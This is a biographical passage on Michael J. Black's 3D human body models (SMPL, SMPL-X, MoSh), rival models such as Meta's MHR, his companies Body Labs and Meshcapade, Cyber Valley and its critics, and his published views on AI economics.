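Conventional motion capture uses reflective markers to work out how a skeleton moves, and treats the movement of skin over bone as an error. MoSh, which Loper, Mahmood and Black published in 2014, recovers the whole body from the same few dozen markers. It searches for a body whose surface would put the markers where the cameras recorded them, and it also estimates where each marker sits on the skin, because this isn't known exactly. A person's build and the markers' positions on the skin stay the same throughout a recording while the pose changes, so several frames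 together can determine all three. A later version converted more than 40 hours of old recordings into SMPL form for AMASS, a collection that researchers use to train models of human movement.

In 2016, SMPLify fitted SMPL to a single photograph. A neural network marked the main joints in the picture, and a search adjusted the model until its joints, seen through a virtual camera, lined up with the marks. About 14 joints give 28 measurements, far fewer than the 82 shape and pose parameters, so SMPLify also used knowledge about bodies, including which poses are common in motion capture and which way knees bend. To limit the effect of misplaced joints, it used a robust penalty that is the same, apart from constants, as the one in Black and Anandan's 1991 motion paper.

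A search like this is slow and can fail when the marked joints are wrong. From 2018, researchers trained neural networks to predict the parameters directly from the image. SMPL suited this approach because it is differentiable, meaning a training program can calculate how a small change in any parameter would move each vertex. The program can then correct the network even when a photograph is labelled only with the positions of some joints. *Monocular Expressive Body Regression through Body-Driven Attention* (2020) extended direct prediction to the hands and face, and found it faster and more accurate than searching.

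The group also extended the body model to the hands and face. MANO (2017) models the hand, including how its surface changes as the fingers bend. FLAME (2017) models the head and its expressions. *Expressive Body Capture* (2019) introduced SMPL-X, which joins body, hands and face in one mesh of 10,475 vertices and has 119 parameters, 10 of them for facial expression.

### A standard and its critics

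SMPL has become "the de facto standard for 3D human representation", according to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck spin-off draws Epic Games to Tübingen* (2026). The society earns money from SMPL licences, so it is not a neutral source, but competitors agree. *SOMA* (2026), which presents a common skeleton and mesh for controlling otherwise incompatible body models, uses the same phrase.

The Max Planck Society holds a US patent on the method, and companies need a paid licence to use the full model commercially. The society offers a free licence for SMPL-Body and related file formats. Several rivals advertise more permissive terms.

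A more technical complaint is that SMPL calculates joints from the surface, so changing a person's build also moves the joints, and an artist cannot lengthen only the forearms. Robotics has a related problem, since a robot's limbs have fixed lengths. *World-Coordinate Human Motion Retargeting via SAM 3D Body* (2025) objects that SMPL's bone lengths vary with both the person and the pose. In the model itself, bone lengths do not vary with the pose, because J depends only on the shape. They do vary in practice when a program estimates the shape afresh in every video frame.

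SMPL describes people in minimal clothing. When a program fits it to someone in a coat, the estimated body shape may include some of the coat's bulk. The group's CAPE model adds clothing as a further layer of offsets, which works best for clothes that follow the body's shape.

Brégier, Fiche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* that the CAESAR scans cover only people aged 18 to 65 from the United States, the Netherlands and Italy, measured in the early 2000s. Bodies sampled at random from SMPL-X average 172 cm in height, whereas 19-year-olds worldwide average about 159 cm for women and 171 cm for men. Loper and colleagues had warned that their approach would probably fail for a model covering both infants and adults, because its pose corrections do not change with body shape.

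Brégier and colleagues, at Naver Labs Europe, built Anny without any scans. They took 1,136 body variations that artists had made for the free program MakeHuman and adjusted the mix to match World Health Organization statistics. Anny's parameters have names such as age and weight, and it covers everyone from babies to the elderly. On scans of adults, Anny had an average error of 2.5 mm, against 1.9 mm for SMPL-X with 300 shape parameters. On scans of children it did better, with 2.0 mm against 3.2 mm, but there were only three of these scans, which is very little evidence. There was no public collection of child scans to test on. Anny's makers also warn that its parameters reflect artists' stereotypes.

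### Meta's rival

The most serious competitor is the Momentum Human Rig, or MHR, which Ferguson, Osman and colleagues (2025) released at Meta. Several of its developers had worked with Black. Romero co-authored SMPL, Ahmed Osman led its successor STAR, and Federica Bogo led SMPLify.

MHR has 127 joints and keeps the skeleton separate from the surface. Sixty-eight parameters set limb lengths and other proportions, and 45 others change the surface without moving the joints. Extra joints along the limbs reduce the "candy wrapper" effect, in which a twisted forearm pinches inward. A small neural network computes the pose corrections, and each correction affects only the area around its joint. Meta learned the body shapes from 7,110 scans, nearly twice as many as SMPL used. Like SMPL, though, MHR applies the same pose corrections to every build, and it doesn't model clothing.

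Ferguson and colleagues report that MHR fits scans of 200 people more closely than SMPL or SMPL-X, with fewer parameters. The advantage may be small when the models have many parameters. ATLAS, Meta's forerunner of MHR, had a reported error of 1.8 mm on the same collection of scans, close to the 1.9 mm that Brégier and colleagues measured for SMPL-X with 300 shape parameters.

*SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) uses MHR in a network that recovers a body from a single photograph. The paper compares this network with CameraHMR and PromptHMR, both co-authored by Black, and with NLF, co-authored by Pons-Moll. The table gives the average error in joint position, in millimetres.

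| Method | 3DPW | EMDB | RICH | Ego-Exo4D, physical activities | Harmony4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CameraHMR | 56.0 | 70.3 | 55.7 | 58.8 | 70.8 |
| PromptHMR | 58.7 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 63.4 | 78.0 |
| NLF | 54.9 | 68.4 | 51.0 | 68.5 | 84.9 |
| SAM 3D Body | 54.8 | 62.9 | 55.0 | 44.3 | 54.0 |

On 3DPW, an older benchmark, the methods perform almost equally well. NLF is the most accurate on RICH, which was part of its training data. The last two columns are more informative because Yang, Kukreja and their co-authors trained their network without the dataset being tested. Their network still had by far the lowest error. In a study with 7,800 participants, people preferred its results by about five to one.

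None of this proves that MHR is a better body model than SMPL. Meta trained the network on 7 million images it had selected to include difficult poses and viewpoints, and a network that predicted SMPL parameters might have gained as much from them.

Austin (2026), in *Better Rigs, Not Bigger Networks*, tried to separate the effect of a better mesh from that of better poses. He built animated avatars by covering a mesh with small coloured blobs, and measured in decibels how closely the rendered pictures matched real video (higher is better). With poses from SAM 3D Body, MHR scored 36.4 against 34.2 for SMPL-X on one dataset, but only 32.5 against 32.1 on another. For two people he could also compare older pose estimates with the new ones. On an MHR mesh, the new poses added 4.9 decibels, about twice the 2.4 gained by changing the mesh from SMPL-X to MHR. Even the 2.4 may overstate MHR's advantage,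 because Austin had to convert the poses from MHR to SMPL-X, which can introduce errors.

*Investigating Anthropometric Fidelity in SAM 3D Body* (2026) argues that MHR's 20 body shape parameters miss local features typical of some medical conditions. The same objection applies to SMPL, which usually uses 10.

Black's group had begun to address SMPL's weaknesses before MHR appeared. STAR (2020) was trained on thousands more scans than SMPL and restricted each pose correction to the area near its joint. SKEL (2023) places a more realistic skeleton inside the SMPL body, so that the shoulder blades slide and the forearms twist as they do in people. It still predicts the skeleton from the skin, so it doesn't give artists the separate controls that MHR offers.

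Some researchers have already switched to MHR. *MHRGait* (2026), for example, uses it to recognise people by their walk. But a decade's worth of software is built for SMPL. In *Fast SAM 3D Body*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made Meta's network up to ten times faster and added a step that converts its output to SMPL, because the programs that control humanoid robots need that format.

### Awards for the body models

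MoSh won the ACM SIGGRAPH Asia Test-of-Time Award in 2024, and SMPL won it in 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *News & Awards*, Black and his four SMPL co-authors also shared the 2025 Mark Everingham Prize, which honours contributions to the computer vision community. The US National Academy of Engineering elected Black in 2026. The institute reports that the academy cited his work on optical flow and his modelling and tracking of the human body.

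## Companies, Cyber Valley and public statements on AI

Black co-founded two companies while he was directing Perceiving Systems. Amazon bought Body Labs in 2017, and Epic Games bought Meshcapade in 2026.

### From patent to company

The Max Planck Society normally owns the inventions of scientists at its institutes. Its subsidiary Max Planck Innovation handles the patents and licenses the technology to companies, sometimes to spin-offs that the scientists themselves have founded. A larger firm that buys a spin-off gets its staff and software, but the society can keep the patents and go on licensing them to others.

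Black used to advise scientists starting a company to stay in the lab until their technology worked. He explains why in *Startup Research*, a 2024 post on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The licensing office takes the same percentage of a new company whether the lab spent one year on the technology or ten, but a company often pays for research by selling shares. If investors put in $2 million and the company is then worth $10 million, the existing owners have given up a fifth of it, perhaps for a year of work that the lab could have done at no cost to them.

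He no longer thinks this applies to AI. He writes that whatever a lab is developing will probably be outdated in 6 to 12 months, so an AI start-up has to do its own research to keep up. It may also find the money more easily than an academic lab. The European Research Council's Starting Grant, which he calls the most prestigious grant for young academics in Europe, provides €1.5 million over five years, and Black considers this "peanuts in AI today". He still warns founders not to build an academic lab inside a company. He thinks researchers should start from the customer's problem and sit with the engineers, but should also be free to publish, because the best ones won't join otherwise. Black bases all of this on his own career and doesn't compare start-ups that worked this way with others that didn't.

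His post *Build what you need and use what you build*, from the same month, applies a similar test to academic work. Black asks his students "Who's your customer?", meaning who needs the result, and he accepts "me" as an answer. His group made a dataset called BEDLAM because it needed synthetic images to train networks that recover bodies from pictures. He told the team that it didn't matter whether a conference accepted the paper. He also tells researchers to keep building on their own ideas. When his group fitted a body model to images in 2007, most of the field was estimating stick figures. Persuading others took many more papers, as well as shared software and data. Sharing them probably helped the companies too, since many of the engineers they might hire or sell to had already used SMPL as students.

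### Body Labs and Amazon

Black founded Body Labs in 2013 with William O'Farrell, Eric Rachlin and Alex Weiss, whom he knew through Brown University and the Max Planck institute. The company was based in Manhattan and licensed technology from his lab. SMPL did not exist until 2015, so the first products must have used earlier body models. Black sat on the board and worked as a science adviser one day a week.

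Body Labs raised $2.2 million in 2014 and $11 million in 2015. Intel Capital led the second round, and Max Planck Innovation, the Max Planck Society's licensing arm, also invested in it.

Many of Body Labs' early products were for the clothing trade. Blue took a few of a customer's measurements and predicted the rest, so that a tailor or online shop could make clothes to fit. Red turned raw 3D scans into clean body models, and Body Labs offered it together with 3dMD, which had built the scanners in Black's department. In June 2017 Body Labs launched SOMA, which estimated a person's shape and movement from ordinary photographs or video, so shops could use it without a scanner, which few shops or customers had.

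Amazon bought Body Labs that October. TechCrunch reported a price of between $50 million and $70 million. Black joined Amazon as a Distinguished Amazon Scholar with the rank of vice president. He held the post from November 2017 to December 2021, again working one day a week, and remained a Max Planck director.

Black writes in *Startup Research* that his main aim was to integrate the team into Amazon and ship products. These included Halo, a fitness band whose app estimated body fat from phone photographs, and Made for You, which produced clothes to a customer's measurements. Amazon discontinued Halo in 2023. Black describes project reviews with Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, as "like a crash business course", and says Amazon's management principles changed how he ran his academic research.

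### Meshcapade

In 2018 Black founded Meshcapade with Naureen Mahmood, a co-author of SMPL, and Talha Zaman. This time the company stayed in Tübingen. Its main product captured body and finger movements with a single camera, such as a phone or webcam, and exported them for animation software. It could follow several people at once, even with a moving camera. On its website, Meshcapade advertised its technology to game studios, clothing companies and robotics firms. The company also handled commercial licences for SMPL.

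The lower cost attracted game studios. According to heise online's *Video recording animations*, conventional motion capture needs a studio full of cameras and sensors, and specialists to clean up the recordings. Most game companies have to rent such a studio. Zaman said Meshcapade had found nearly all its customers by word of mouth.

In 2022 Meshcapade won a new start-up prize from the Max Planck Society and the Stifterverband, a German association that funds science. Black became its chief scientist that December, again for one day a week. In June 2023 the company raised $6 million in a seed round, the first large investment in a young company, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *News & Awards*. Matrix, an American venture capital firm, led the round. The sum was nearly four times the Starting Grant that Black had in mind when he compared academic and commercial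 funding.

### The sale to Epic Games

On 18 February 2026, the Max Planck Society announced the sale of Meshcapade to Epic, which makes the Unreal Engine for games and film. Neither side disclosed the price. Epic said it would open an office in Tübingen, and the Meshcapade team joined its AI research group. Kim Libreri, now Epic's chief technology officer, had worked with Black's optical flow method on *What Dreams May Come* almost thirty years earlier.

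Max Planck Innovation now licenses SMPL directly to existing and new customers, according to the Max Planck Society, so the sale did not give Epic control of the model, and Epic's competitors can still use it. Max Planck Innovation's managing director, Bram Wijlands, said that SMPL had earned the society "substantial license revenue" but gave no figure. The announcement doesn't include the terms on which Epic may use the model.

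Meshcapade shut down its online platforms on 18 April. Two months later, Epic presented Unreal Engine 5.8 with a free add-on that produces body animation from one camera. Epic confirms in *MetaHuman 5.8 is now available* that the add-on comes from integrating Meshcapade's motion capture. MetaHuman is Epic's system for making realistic digital people, and until then its video capture had covered only the face.

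An animator films a performance, imports the video and runs the add-on, which processes it on the animator's own computer. The add-on estimates face and body motion separately, even when both come from the same recording. The result controls a MetaHuman's skeleton, and the animator can edit it like any other animation. Epic hasn't said whether the software first fits an SMPL body to the video, but it seems likely because Meshcapade described its products as built on SMPL.

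The add-on is still experimental. Epic Games' *MetaHuman Animation from Mono Video Capture in Unreal Engine* warns that experimental features are not ready for production and that Epic may change or remove them. Body capture works only on Windows. In June, Digital Production's *MetaHuman gets markerless mocap* (2026) noted that Epic had published no accuracy figures and hadn't shown how well the software handles hidden limbs, moving cameras or several actors. The magazine recommended the add-on for rough drafts and small productions, and advised film and game studios to test it thoroughly before relying on it.

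The same release can also turn a 3D mesh of a whole person into a MetaHuman. Epic attributes this feature to its own MetaHuman database and credits Meshcapade only with the motion capture, although the feature sounds similar to the mesh alignment behind SMPL. The add-on doesn't replace everything that Meshcapade offered. For example, a clothing company can't use it to get a customer's measurements.

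Patrick Cramer, the president of the Max Planck Society, called the sale "truly remarkable" but added that Europe must keep the full commercialisation of technologies like SMPL, not only the founding of companies. Wijlands took the sale as proof that German AI "can scale locally". Both have a point, since the new office keeps the work in Tübingen and the society keeps the licence income, but any profit from the MetaHuman products goes to an American company. American investors had also led the funding rounds of both Body Labs and Meshcapade. Cramer's aim would therefore require European investors to fund the later stages, when a company needs far more money than a research grant provides.

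### From director to emeritus

Black's full title at Epic is vice president of digital human research, according to Cyber Valley's *Prof. Michael J. Black*. Neither that source nor the announcements of the sale give the date he took the post or the date he became emeritus. The Max Planck Society was still calling him a director on 18 February.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems had five directors in April 2025 but listed only four by May 2026. If Black was the one who left, he probably became emeritus in spring 2026, after the sale. Many other pages are out of date. His page at the institute still calls him managing director, a post that rotates among the directors and that Christoph Keplinger held by July 2025. An older Cyber Valley profile, *Michael J. Black*, still describes him as a serving director.

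An emeritus director stops running a department but keeps a connection to the institute. For instance, when the radio astronomer Anton Zensus stepped down in February 2026, he remained a scientific member of the society, according to the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy's *Prof. Dr. J. Anton Zensus concludes his tenure* (2026). Black's arrangement may differ, and it isn't clear whether he works for Epic full-time.

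The future of Perceiving Systems is also unclear. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems still listed the department in May 2026, but Max Planck departments are built around their directors. A successor can choose another subject, so the group that made SMPL may not continue in its present form.

### Cyber Valley and the protests over Amazon

In 2015 Black proposed an alliance to make the region around Stuttgart and Tübingen a world leader in AI. It began in 2016 as Cyber Valley, with Black as its spokesperson. The Max Planck Society and the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen provided the research, and the state of Baden-Württemberg provided much of the money. Early industrial partners included Bosch, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and the car-parts maker ZF. Black also led the founding of Cyber Valley's doctoral school.

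The alliance was meant to keep researchers in the region and help them start companies there. Its network of start-ups grew from 25 in September 2021 to almost 70 a few years later, and Meshcapade was one of the first members, according to Cyber Valley. The number of members does not measure how many became lasting businesses, or how many would have started anyway.

Amazon joined the alliance in 2017 and announced a research centre in Tübingen the same month it bought Body Labs. Black and another director, Bernhard Schölkopf, took part-time posts with the company. In 2018 residents and students formed a protest group called NoCyberValley. They objected to corporate influence on public research and feared that the results would be used for surveillance or weapons. They also expected rents to rise. Students occupied a university lecture hall late that year, but in November 2019 the town council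 voted to sell Amazon a building plot.

Cyber Valley replied that its scientists did basic research, published the results openly and did no work for the military. It also set up a Public Advisory Board, which considers the ethical and social effects of projects proposed to the Cyber Valley research fund. This answered only part of the criticism. Anyone can use published research, including an army or a police force, and the board has no say over what Amazon does in its own laboratory.

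### Company posts and conflicts of interest

During the protests Black was both a vice president at Amazon and the spokesperson of an alliance that Amazon had joined. For much of 2018 he was also managing director of the institute. His CV at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows similar overlaps before and after:

| Company post, one day a week | Terms as managing director in the same period |
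|---|---|
| Body Labs, January 2013 to October 2017 | February 2013 to June 2015 |
| Amazon, November 2017 to December 2021 | March to November 2018 |
| Meshcapade, from December 2022 | From July 2023; Keplinger by July 2025 |

Black listed these posts in a published conflict-of-interest disclosure covering corporate activity worth more than $5,000 in the previous five years. It also lists research funding from Intel, NVIDIA, Meta and Amazon, which he describes as unrestricted. He had financial interests in Amazon, Meshcapade and Datagen, a maker of synthetic training data that also published an interview with him about body models. He also declares an interest in the commercial licensing of Max Planck technology that he helped invent.

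A scientist who can spend one day a week in a company has less reason to leave public research altogether, and companies can pay for computing power that a grant can't. Black's main argument for such posts is that scientists who deal with customers learn which problems matter, and that a start-up can put a good idea into use quickly.

But a director chooses what a publicly funded department works on, and may own shares in a company that would profit from that choice. A doctoral student may also find it hard to tell whether a project serves their thesis or their supervisor's company. The disclosure lets outsiders see that these interests existed, which is more than many scientists offer. It doesn't give the size of the shareholdings or identify who made the decisions when the institute dealt with one of Black's companies.

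### Public statements on AI

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model meant to help scientists find and summarise research. Black asked it about subjects he knew and reported on Twitter that its answers were wrong or biased every time but "sounded right and authoritative". He called this dangerous because false text that reads like science could slip into real papers. Meta, one of the companies he lists as funding his research, withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

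By 2024 he was writing about the economics of AI. In *Good-enough AI and the commoditization of intelligence*, he argues that people of ordinary intelligence do most jobs, so most employers will not need anything smarter. Once cheap, open models reach that level, he argues, AI becomes a commodity. He compares this with personal computers, which people replaced less often once they were fast enough for email and the web. He predicts that demand for training large models will fall and that more computing will move to phones and laptops.

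In *The AI tariff?*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in April 2025, Black wrote that the real risk is "the joblessness and the social disruption" that AI will cause. He argued that Americans who want tariffs on cheap Chinese goods to protect jobs should worry about cheap AI for the same reason. He was pointing out an inconsistency and said he was not arguing for a tariff on AI. He expected China and Europe to cope better than the United States, China because its government puts stability first and Europe because it has an established system for sharing wealth. His argument depends on his earlier prediction, because if the best AI stays expensive or in the hands of a few companies, getting there first could matter much more than he expects.
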